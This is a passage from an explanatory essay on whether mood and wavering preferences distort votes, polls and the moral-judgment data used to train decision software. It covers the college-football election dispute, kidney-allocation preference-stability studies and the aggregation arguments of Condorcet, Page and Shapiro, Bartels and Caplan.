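These studies suggest that moods sometimes shift what people tell a pollster, but nobody has yet established when. Their questions were mainly about leaders and parties. Answers about a specific policy, like the town's traffic ban, might be more or less sensitive to mood.

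### College football and the vote

Healy and colleagues also studied real votes, using college football because many Americans care about it intensely and the government has nothing to do with who wins. For 62 leading teams, they compared the results of games just before elections with the votes for president, senator and governor in each team's home county between 1964 and 2006. A win on the last weekend before the election was associated with about one extra percentage point for the party already holding the office.

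Good teams might happen to play in places that favour incumbents, so the researchers used betting odds, available from 1985, to estimate each team's chance of winning. They then measured how far the result departed from that estimate. A team favoured by 20 points has a 92.5 percent chance of winning, so a victory counts as only 0.075 of a surprise win and a defeat as −0.925. Each win above expectation in the ten days before an election added 1.61 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share. A win by the 20-point favourite would therefore add only about 0.1 points to the party's expected share, and a defeat would subtract about 1.5.

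Further checks supported the finding. Healy and colleagues ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one, and found that games played after the election did not predict the vote. Football results did not change turnout either, so the effect did not come from cheerful people being more likely to vote. For the twenty teams with the biggest crowds, the estimated effect of a win was 2.4 points.

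In 2015, the political scientists Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes argued that the finding was probably a false positive, a pattern that had arisen by chance. In a follow-up letter, they said they did not dispute the research design (Fowler and Montagnes, 2015). But a good design removes only systematic bias. Over a few decades, teams may still happen to win more often in counties where incumbents did well for other reasons. Journals are also more likely to publish a surprising effect than a failure to find one, so chance results are over-represented in print.

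Past games and elections can't be rerun, so Fowler and Montagnes tested for other patterns that should appear if the football effect were real. Sometimes a county votes on the same day for one office held by a Democrat and another held by a Republican. A good mood should help both incumbent parties, and comparing the two races removes any local swing towards one party. The Associated Press (2015) reported that the football effect did not appear in these elections. It was also no stronger in counties with more college football fans, as measured by Facebook "likes", or in races where the incumbent was standing again, and professional football had no effect.

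Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied in *Determining false-positives requires considering the totality of evidence* (2015) that their critics had ignored the two strongest parts of the original study, the surprise wins and the basketball survey. They argued that the football result could be a fluke only if teams had been systematically lucky just before elections over many years. This overstates the case, because chance variation in the vote totals could produce the same pattern even if the teams' luck was normal. The basketball survey is better evidence because it used different people and a different sport, but it measured opinions rather than votes.

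They also disagreed about professional football. Gelman (2015), in *Are you ready for some smashmouth FOOTBALL?*, published comments from both sides. Malhotra was not surprised that professional games had no effect, because the teams play in big cities with plenty of other entertainment, while in Norman, Oklahoma, the college team is the main event. Fowler answered that local television ratings suggested otherwise. He added that Healy and colleagues had cited, as evidence that games affect mood, a study linking professional football to domestic violence. Malhotra said they had cited it only for its method, but their working paper lists it among the evidence that sport affects well-being.

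Some of Fowler and Montagnes's tests are less decisive than others. Healy and colleagues had predicted that happy voters would favour the status quo, which could help the incumbent party even when its candidate is new. The failure in counties with two different incumbent parties and the lack of a stronger effect among keen fans are harder to explain away.

### Testing the football result on later elections

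The dispute resumed in the *Journal of Politics* in 2023. Matthew Graham, Gregory Huber, Malhotra and Mo re-examined three findings: the football effect, Healy and Malhotra's on tornadoes, and Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels's on droughts and floods. They specified their analyses in advance and added data from later elections. Each finding held up well in some respects and badly in others. The football estimates became weaker but were mostly still in the incumbent party's favour, and Graham and colleagues considered the evidence broadly supportive.

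Fowler and Montagnes disagreed with this conclusion. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, published in The Journal of Politics, they argued that the statistical evidence for a real effect should have grown stronger as data accumulated. When they looked at the new elections alone, most estimates were in the opposite direction to the original effect, and they could rule out an effect as large as the original one.

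The main disagreement is about whether to combine old and new data. Suppose 1,000 observations produce an estimate of 1.6 points purely by chance, and another 400 produce an estimate of zero. If each observation counts equally, the combined estimate is 1.6 × 1,000 / 1,400, or about 1.1 points, because it still includes the chance result. Combining the data makes sense for someone who wants the best overall estimate and trusts the original data, but the new data alone is a better test of whether the original result was a fluke.

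The two sides disagreed about which data was new. The original betting-odds analysis began in 1985, so Graham and colleagues counted 1980–84 as new, along with the elections after 2006. Fowler and Montagnes objected that the original study had already used the 1980–84 elections in its analyses without betting odds, so any luck in those vote totals would carry over. Graham and colleagues had also called those years "in-sample" in their own advance plan.

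They also disagreed about how to weight the tests. Fowler and Montagnes weighted them equally. Graham and colleagues objected that this gave two thirds of the weight to one hypothesis, that the effect is stronger in some places than others. Using the weights and years they preferred, Graham and colleagues found that the new data strengthened the case for an effect, though they accepted that the original study had overstated it.

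The researchers agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Fowler thinks the effect is probably too small to matter, though not exactly zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes*, expects effects that are usually small and vary a lot from case to case. He doubts that there is enough data to learn much more without a strong theory. Consistent with this, Müller and Kneafsey found no link between match results and support for incumbents or government parties in Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020. The evidence that moods change votes is therefore weak, and the figure of 1.61 points is almost certainly too high.

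### Sharks, droughts and tornadoes

Achen and Bartels also famously claimed that shark attacks lost President Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916. That summer, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast. In November, Wilson's share of the vote fell by about three points in four beach counties, compared with the rest of the state.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack was associated with a loss of half a point for the president's party in the county where it happened, but they could not distinguish this loss from no effect. They then compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state-level results from presidential elections without any shark attacks. In 32 percent of these results, the gap between coastal and inland counties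 was at least as large as the one in New Jersey.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never expected ordinary shark attacks to matter. In 1916, the beach resorts had vacancy rates of 75 percent in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. They also gave historical reasons for their choice of counties. This is a reasonable defence of the New Jersey study, but it makes the finding much less relevant to moods, because a hotel owner who lost a summer's income and thinks the government should have helped has a complaint, even if it is unfair.

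Research on other disasters has the same problem. Achen and Bartels reported that voters punished incumbents for droughts and wet spells in most twentieth-century elections, and *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?* cites evidence that voters punished the president's party for tornado damage. Politicians can prepare for tornadoes and send aid afterwards, so voters may be judging how they handled the disaster. Fowler and Montagnes think Graham and colleagues' results show that these effects, too, are probably false positives or overestimates. Even if the effects are real, mood may not be the cause.

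### Could a football game decide an election?

Even if the original football estimate is right, a game would rarely change who wins. The estimate covers only the team's home county, and most of a state's voters live elsewhere. Gelman calculated that a game would shift the result by at most 0.2 percent in any state, and with several teams playing, some wins and losses would offset each other. A shift that small could decide an extremely close race, but so could many other small events, such as a traffic jam or a misprinted leaflet.

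Gelman has a broader reason for doubting large effects, which he calls the piranha principle. If football games could move votes by several points, we would expect shark attacks, heatwaves and dozens of other events to do the same. But with so many large effects, election results would swing unpredictably, and researchers would struggle to detect any one of them. Unless college football is special for some reason nobody has explained, most of these effects are small.

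However, football studies compare counties with one another, so, like the long panel surveys, they would miss a mood that affected the whole country equally. There is no good evidence that such a mood has decided an election, partly because it would be very hard to detect.

### Why voters' mistakes may not spoil politicians' incentives

Even if moods affect votes more than this evidence suggests, politicians would not necessarily have less reason to govern well, though a football result could undo their work. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, by Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2014), shows this with a series of mathematical models. Elections are a way to select good politicians and to give them a reason to try hard. Fowler and Montagnes write in *The Journal of Politics* that irrational voting is bad for selection but could either strengthen or weaken incentives.

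A simpler example than their models shows how. Suppose a mayor's record gives her a lead of d points, and voters' moods add a random swing that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ points. Her chance of re-election is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If the mayor leads by six points and moods typically shift the margin by only two, she has a 99.9 percent chance of winning. Gaining another point would add only about 0.1 percentage points to that chance, so she has little reason to work harder. If moods typically shift the margin by six points, her chance of winning is 84 percent and another point adds almost four percentage points, which gives her more reason to work. But voters are then worse at selecting good mayors, because they reject one with a clearly better record 16 percent of the time.

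In a level race, moodier voters instead weaken a politician's incentive to win an extra point. That point raises her chance of winning by 19 percentage points if moods typically shift the result by two points, but by only about seven if they shift it by six. Because the effect depends on how close the race is, showing that people make mistakes when they vote doesn't by itself show that politicians will neglect voters.

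This defence works for elections because voters' moods affect the rules through politicians, who can respond to the risk of losing office. In the town's daily poll, the residents' answers become the rule directly. A passing mood there can't push a politician to work harder, and if it is strong enough, it opens or closes the road.

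## Do moral judgments collected to guide machines hold still?

The town's software at least collects residents' views on the decision it is about to make. A learned preference model relies on judgments of earlier cases, so an answer somebody gave on a bad afternoon can affect decisions for years. Researchers have often built such models for moral choices that people can't easily make one at a time. When a self-driving car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone. A kidney exchange, which lets patients swap willing but incompatible donors, involves more possible combinations than a committee could compare.

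### Teaching a machine what a public prefers

Projects that collect moral judgments to guide machines usually start by showing people two options and asking which is better. The Moral Machine, a website, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors were, for example, 49 percentage points more likely to spare a group of young characters than a group of elderly ones.

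Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the website's data into a decision procedure. They took about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, fitted a statistical model to each visitor's choices, and combined these into a single model. For a new dilemma, the software uses the combined model to predict how the visitors would rank the possible outcomes, then applies an aggregation rule. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, many common aggregation rules would all accept the outcome with the highest typical score. This avoids an argument about which rule to use, but only because the combined model has already reduced a million people's disagreements to one typical score per outcome, with some random variation around it.

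The best-known kidney project is smaller and easier to follow. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. They kept the three most popular answers, which were age, drinking and general health, and gave each one two possible values. That made eight patient profiles, and another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive score p and assumes that:

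probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the younger patient about 60 percent of the time, because 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 0.60.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. Even so, their simulated exchange matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Noothigattu and colleagues objected that the scores measure how often people prefer a patient, not how much more they value that patient. If people choose the younger of two patients 90 percent of the time, that doesn't mean they value the younger one nine times as much. This mattered little for breaking ties, because the simulated matches hardly changed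 when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. But the order mattered a great deal, and a small shift in opinion could swap two profiles with close scores.

Neither project planned to ask anyone the same question twice. Visitors to the Moral Machine could return, but each session drew 13 dilemmas from millions of possibilities. The statistical analysis by Awad and colleagues formally assumes that a person would respond to a dilemma the same way wherever it appeared in the series. The format of the questions may also affect the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the apparent wish to treat some lives as worth more than others comes from the website's trolley-style dilemmas, which force people to choose who dies.

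### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answers when asked again, in two small studies with 19 and 52 people in the final analysis. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

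Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain ten more years of life than the second, had a dependent relative, would be able to work and was less obese. People chose the same patient in the easy cases about 99 percent of the time. The other three pairs were meant to be controversial, and the researchers report in their summary that people changed their answers to such cases 10 to 18 percent of the time. The figures in their detailed results are a little lower, at about 5 to 10 percent in the first study, which gave four facts about each patient, and 12 to 14 percent in the second, which gave five. Some people always chose the same patient in a controversial case, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

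On close cases, people seem to waver about as much over who should get a kidney as over invented politicians. In Jenke and King's surveys of political choices, 23 percent of people switched, meaning that their two answers differed. Boerstler and colleagues instead counted how often people departed from their own most common answer, which gives a lower figure for the same amount of wavering. Someone who departs from it 14 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent. Because participants differed a lot from one another, the group average would be somewhat lower, around 20 percent.

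People wavered most between patients to whom, by the researchers' estimates, they gave nearly equal priority. On the controversial cases, they typically took eight seconds over answers that departed from their usual one and six seconds over the rest. They seem to have slowed down because the case was hard, so haste doesn't explain the changes well. Accidental choices don't explain them either, because a window in the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

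That is a problem for anyone training a model, because close cases are the most informative. If someone chooses a patient who would gain 20 years over one who would gain none, the choice reveals very little about how that person weighs years of life against dependent children. The training questions have to include cases where the two considerations conflict, and people's answers are least reliable in those cases.

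Using a person's earlier answers to pick the most informative next question may not help if their preferences change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested software that does this in simulations. One version recovered well after the simulated person changed their mind, provided there were only a few features. When there were many features and the change was drastic, this kind of software did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on the old answers.

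Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. The real gap is probably wider than seven points, because the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so should have been more accurate. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person also comes from training on only 60 choices. When the researchers generated choices from a fixed set of priorities, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

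### Changed answers and changed weights

In the later and larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time. They tried to separate wavering from a change in how people decide. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each patient had eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons between patients appeared twice in every session.

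For each person and each repeated case, the researchers calculated:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

A score of 1 means that the person always gave the same answer, and 0.5 means that they gave each answer half the time. The measure makes people who answer at random look more consistent than they are, because it counts whichever answer they gave more often as their usual one. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would score about 0.66 on average, which means departing from their usual answer 34 percent of the time. The 20 percent departure rate on the hardest cases is therefore more than half the rate that chance would produce.

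Model stability measures whether the person's apparent priorities stayed the same. The researchers fitted a model to each session's 60 choices, had the models from two sessions predict the answers to 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected for lucky agreement:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80 percent of comparisons and chance alone would give 50 percent, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The researchers then divided people into four groups:

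| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

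Each measure split participants at the median, so about half had to count as unstable however steady they were. The group sizes therefore can't show what share of the public is unstable.

The groups do differ in how accurately a model predicts their choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. A single model trained on everyone's choices narrowed the gap to 5 points but made more errors for all four groups.

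Part of the 16 points is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model of their view will mispredict one answer in five. A model that has gone out of date is more worrying. In three of four tests, errors for the group that was unstable on both measures increased with the number of questions since training. Steady noise would not cause that increase, so it suggests that some people's weights were changing.

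### How a changed weight moves a kidney

In one of the repeated cases, Patient A has no dependents, doesn't drink, has no criminal record and is obese. Patient B has three dependents, had one drink a day, has committed two serious crimes and is of normal weight. The two are otherwise the same.

With several features, the Bradley–Terry model gives each feature a weight and adds up the differences:

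ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose a participant's weights are +0.5 for each dependent, −0.6 for each crime, −0.2 for each daily drink and −0.1 for each step up the obesity scale, on which A is two steps above B. (These weights are invented, but the patients come from the study.) The sum is then:

0.5 × (0 − 3) − 0.6 × (0 − 2) − 0.2 × (0 − 1) − 0.1 × (3 − 1) = −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.3

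A negative total favours B. The model gives A a 43 percent chance of being chosen, so software that follows the likelier choice gives the kidney to B.

A week later, the participant judges crime a little more harshly, and the weight moves from −0.6 to −0.8. The crime term rises from 1.2 to 1.6, the total becomes +0.1, and A's chance rises to 52 percent, so the kidney now goes to A. The participant's view has barely changed, but only one patient can receive the kidney, so the software turns a near tie into a definite decision.

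Even with the original weights, the model gives this participant a 43 percent chance of choosing A, so a switch from B to A needn't mean that their priorities have changed. They might also be indifferent between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues accept that a consistent person could change their answer for this reason, but point out that the patients care which of them is chosen.

### Tired or wiser?

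People with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the software should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have discovered what they cared about by working through dozens of cases, in which case the later answers are better. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the choices alone, because someone who has stopped reading the line about drinking makes the same choices as someone who has decided that drinking shouldn't count.

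The narrowing continued even though sessions were about two days apart, by which time ordinary tiredness should have worn off. This is weak evidence that such tiredness wasn't the cause. But people can also get bored with a study as a whole, and that boredom can last from one session to the next.

The same difficulty arises with people who kept using many features and changing their answers. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have been judging each case on its merits because a life was at stake. It would make sense to keep questioning people who are still undecided, but those who were judging each case carefully might want to see their inconsistencies and resolve them.

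Asking participants for their reasons would help. "I decided that past crimes shouldn't matter" is a reason to update the model, while "I only looked at the first few lines" is a reason not to. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports such a study, based on interviews with 20 members of the public about how kidneys ought to be allocated. But interviews take much longer than collecting clicks, and people don't always know how they decide. When Keswani and colleagues asked those who had finished all five sessions to rate the importance of each feature, the ratings matched the choices least well among people with the most stable answers, who named more features than they seemed to use. Reasons are therefore useful for checking choices, but they can't replace them.

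### Lay people, imaginary patients and a few days

Most participants in these studies had no stake in the outcome, and no real patient gained or lost a kidney. Doctors' judgments might be steadier because they have thought about such cases before, or less steady because they notice more complications. This matters because professionals tend to make up most of the participants when pairwise judgments feed into real policy. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that the US transplant network collected such judgments from 431 people while redesigning its priorities for kidneys from deceased donors. About 65 percent worked at transplant hospitals, and about 1 percent came from the general public. Larkin told the committees using the results that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey".

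The instability may extend beyond judgments about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 percent of people reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others. But nobody has repeated the Moral Machine's dilemmas with the same visitors on this scale, so the stability of those 40 million decisions is unknown.

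The studies were also short. Even people who completed all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions took only about eight days on average, too little time for parenthood, illness or a public debate to change many minds. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions. Those who stayed may well have been more conscientious than those who left, in which case the public would be less consistent than the results suggest.

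The most important gap for governments is that neither study tested whether the group's decision changed between sessions. In one of the controversial cases, 53 percent of all choices favoured the first patient, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that it is hard to be certain of the group's choice. The lead is narrow, but if individuals' changes offset each other, the same patient may have been ahead in every session.

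## Do individual changes cancel out in a large electorate?

Many political scientists believe that a group's choice usually stays the same when its members waver, a question the kidney studies left open. With thousands of voters, most individual changes should offset each other, so an electorate could be steady even if many of its members are not. Political scientists call this idea the "miracle of aggregation".

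The idea that individual changes cancel out in a large electorate is the main reply to the premise that unstable answers change collective outcomes. The reply works well if people's errors are independent and equally common on both sides. If either condition fails, a large electorate can repeatedly get a close decision wrong.

### Condorcet's jury and the rational public

The mathematics goes back to a theorem about juries published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Suppose every juror has the same chance, above one half, of reaching the correct verdict, and jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time,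 the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a jury of three and about 98 percent of the time in a jury of 101.

Jurors are all trying to establish the same fact, whereas residents voting on a traffic ban want different things. To apply the idea to the town, we have to call a resident's answer "right" if it matches their own settled preference, and the result right if it matches the majority's settled preference. Noise then causes some supporters to be recorded as opponents, and vice versa.

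The best-known political version of the argument is *The Rational Public*, a 1992 book by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. Their earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988), offered two reasons why public opinion can be reliable even when individual answers are not. Random measurement errors cancel across many respondents, and people's temporary changes of opinion offset one another. The paper also extended Condorcet's argument to policy. If each person has a reasonable chance of judging correctly whether a policy serves their interests or the common good, a majority of independent judges has a much better chance.

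### Independent noise

Suppose that 52 percent of the town's residents have a settled preference for the ban and that everybody votes. Each person gives their usual answer with probability 0.87, the figure that fits 23 percent instability if everyone is equally consistent, and one person's slip tells us nothing about anyone else's. The expected yes vote comes from supporters who answer as usual and opponents who slip:

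0.52 × 0.87 + 0.48 × 0.13 = 0.4524 + 0.0624 = 0.5148

Recorded support is therefore about 51.5 percent. Noise narrows the lead but cannot reverse it on average, because supporters outnumber opponents and both groups make mistakes equally often.

Bad luck can still reverse it on a particular day. Each person's answer has a variance of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.1131, so the standard deviation of the yes vote is √(0.1131 × number of voters). The expected cushion above a tie grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical swing grows only with its square root. Treating the swings as a bell curve gives these results:

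| Voters | Expected yes votes above half | Typical random swing | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 11 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 148 | 34 | 0.0005% |

A village of 100 would get the wrong result a third of the time. In the town of 10,000, it would happen about once in 500 years of daily polls. About 2,300 residents would change their answer from one day to the next, but the total would typically move by only about 50 votes.

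The result is fairly good even if 46 percent of residents have no view and toss a coin. If 52 percent of the rest favour the ban, expected support is 51.1 percent, and the coin tosses would overturn that majority about once every four years.

In the story of the rainy morning, however, a net 201 supporters switched sides overnight. Independent random changes would almost never add up to such a large shift. Rain could cause one, and so could a question that mentions ambulances, because each reaches everybody at once.

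### A common shock

Now suppose that each day's mood raises or lowers recorded support by a random amount, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. With everything else unchanged, 51.48 percent still vote yes on an average day. The wrong side wins whenever mood lowers support by more than 1.48 points, or 0.74 standard deviations (1.48 / 2), which happens 23 percent of the time.

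The town would get the wrong result on about 84 days a year, and a city of a million would do no better, because the additional voters would share the same mood. A wide majority protects against this much better than a large electorate does. With 55 percent true support, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 3 percent, and with 60 percent it falls to about one in 10,000.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, or even heat and noise can push voters' judgements the same way. Once we account for the day's mood, people's remaining errors may well be independent. But if that mood has lowered expected support for the right option to 49 percent, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. The entry calls the idea that huge groups are infallible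 "untenable", but finds the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable easier to defend.

The 2-point figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence that moods shift real votes that much. Advertising is a clearer example of a brief push in one direction. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes a study of a Texas governor's race in which a large television advertising purchase raised a candidate's support by seven points a day later. After two days, the researchers could detect no effect. If advertising could do the same to opinion on the traffic ban, it would close or reopen the road for a day. In an election, advertising matters most at the end of the campaign. Bartels cites another study suggesting that George W. Bush's narrow victory in 2000 depended on him having more money for advertisements in closely contested states in the final weeks.

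### When one side is less consistent

Take away the mood and suppose instead that supporters of the ban give their usual answer 80 percent of the time, while opponents do so 95 percent of the time. Perhaps the supporters are mostly tired young parents and the opponents are drivers who have thought about little else. Expected recorded support is:

0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.416 + 0.024 = 0.44

The ban loses by 12 points even though most people in the town want it. Among 100 voters, the true majority would win by luck about 3 percent of the time, and among 10,000 it would almost never win. Support would have to exceed 60 percent for the ban to be likely to win a majority of the recorded vote.

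This error is hard to notice. Supporters would switch answers 32 percent of the time and opponents 9.5 percent, which averages 21 percent across the town, close to the 23 percent that Jenke and King measured. The daily total would stay near 44 percent, so the poll would look steady. To find the error, the town would have to poll the same people many times and check whether those who usually vote yes depart from their usual answer more often than those who usually vote no.

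A much smaller difference could reverse a close vote. If supporters were 85 percent consistent and opponents 88 percent, recorded support would be 49.96 percent. Age groups in Jenke and King's surveys differed by more than that. Instability was about 27 percent in the youngest group and about 16 percent in the oldest, which corresponds to consistencies of about 84 and 91 percent. If every supporter belonged to the youngest group and every opponent to the oldest, the ban's recorded support would be 48 percent. No real issue divides people so neatly, and people answer familiar questions more consistently than they choose between invented candidates, but the young and the old do disagree about many policies.

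Direct evidence shows that unequal noise affects opinion polls. The political scientist Scott Althaus found in *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (1996) that badly informed Americans answered policy questions more randomly than well-informed ones. They also chose "no opinion" more often, which removes them from the count. In the town, if one supporter in ten pressed "don't know" and every opponent answered, 4,680 votes for the ban would lose to 4,800 against. Althaus concluded that small, well-informed groups can have a large influence on the totals. Because informed people tend to be richer, polls can overstate how much of the population holds conservative views on economics.

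### What steady polls can rule out

Page and Shapiro found extensive evidence that American opinion on policy was steady. They collected 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had repeated at least once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58 percent of them, the public's answer never changed by as much as 6 percentage points, roughly the amount needed to be confident that a change was not just sampling error. Of the 556 changes that were at least that large, 44 percent were smaller than 10 points.

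Page and Shapiro also looked for opinion that fluctuated, which they defined as making at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three changes within four years. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to show this, and opinion fluctuated on 31 of those, or 18 percent.

Random answers could not have produced all this steadiness. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, every yes-or-no question would have come out near 50–50, but some had lopsided majorities. Most of the changes also had an obvious reason. During recessions, for instance, fewer Americans wanted money spent on the space programme.

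These figures make large, frequent common shocks to policy opinion unlikely. But they could miss a reversal in a close decision, because a fall from 52 to 47 percent would count as no change by the 6-point standard. Like the long panel surveys, they can also miss a brief shift in opinion. And we would expect a steady total even if one side were always less consistent than the other, so steadiness does not rule out unequal noise.

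Page and Shapiro also accepted that people can respond sensibly to bad information. In their account, changes of opinion largely follow what the media report, and officials sometimes mislead the media, especially about foreign affairs. For example, the public might support a war because it believes a false report of an attack.

### Would better-informed voters choose differently?

A person may give the same answer every day and still regret it after learning more. Testing for this requires a guess at how people would vote if they knew more. Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, made such a guess for the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how the vote changed with political knowledge by comparing well-informed and badly informed voters with similar social and demographic characteristics, then predicted how each person would have voted with full information.

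On average, a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the probability predicted if that person were fully informed. These differences only partly cancelled out across the electorate, so the popular vote still differed from the predicted informed result by an average of three points. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

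Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He found that simulated informed opinion was sometimes more conservative than actual opinion and sometimes more progressive, so adjusting every poll in the same direction would not correct them all.

Miller (1996) was more encouraging about American elections, finding that individual voters often made errors but that the error in the overall result was small. Bartels also found that adding up the votes removed much of the error. Whether the remaining three-point error matters depends on the margin. It would reverse a 52–48 vote on the traffic ban but not a 60–40 vote.

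Bartels's method also treats the difference between informed people and demographically similar uninformed people as the effect of information. But people who follow politics closely may differ in other ways that standard demographic data do not capture, such as caring more about ideology. Part of the three-point figure could therefore come from these other differences, which teaching people about politics would not remove.

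### Mistakes that most people share

The economist Bryan Caplan criticises the miracle of aggregation more harshly in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argues that voters' errors compound because most people make the same ones. In one American survey, 41 percent of respondents thought foreign aid was among the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14 percent said the same of Social Security, the public pension scheme. Foreign aid is a tiny share of the budget, and Social Security is the largest single programme. Few people could underestimate so small a share, so the overestimates mostly don't cancel out.

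Caplan's main evidence is a survey that asked economists and the public the same questions. When asked why the economy was not doing better, 47 percent of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80 percent of economists said it was no reason at all. He checked whether economists' answers differed because they had comfortable lives or right-wing opinions. Adjusting for income, job security, sex and race reduced the gap only mildly, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly larger.

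Caplan thinks that people keep such beliefs because they are pleasant to hold and do the believer almost no harm. Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin their life, but a vote based on a mistaken belief about immigration will almost never change an election result. He argues that people who were merely ignorant would be unsure, whereas many are confident and get angry when contradicted.

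The budget figures are strong evidence of shared error, because there is a correct answer to compare them with. The immigration figures are weaker evidence, because economists may have blind spots of their own, and someone who accepts everything they say about wages and taxes may still want less immigration for other reasons. Page and Shapiro would also ask who is better able than the public to judge the public's interests.

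However, Caplan's argument does not show that people's wants are unstable, because a false belief that lasts for decades will produce consistent votes. If most residents wrongly believed that the traffic ban delayed ambulances, they would vote it down every day, and the town could not correct the mistake by polling more often or averaging the answers. It would have to publish the ambulance times, and residents would have to believe them.

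### The public as a thermostat

Public opinion can also change because the government has done what people asked. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied Americans' preferences for more or less government spending and compared the public to the device that controls a heating system. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. In the simplest version of the model:

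demand for more = preferred level − current policy

Suppose the typical resident wants ten car-free streets and the town has four, so the resident wants six more. If the town then closes five more streets to traffic, the resident wants only one more. A newspaper might report that enthusiasm for car-free streets had collapsed, although the typical resident still wants ten in total and the town now has nine.

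Demand would also have fallen to one if the town had done nothing and the typical resident had changed their mind and come to want only five streets. The town cannot tell these possibilities apart by asking only whether there should be more, so it has to compare the answers with what it has done in the meantime.

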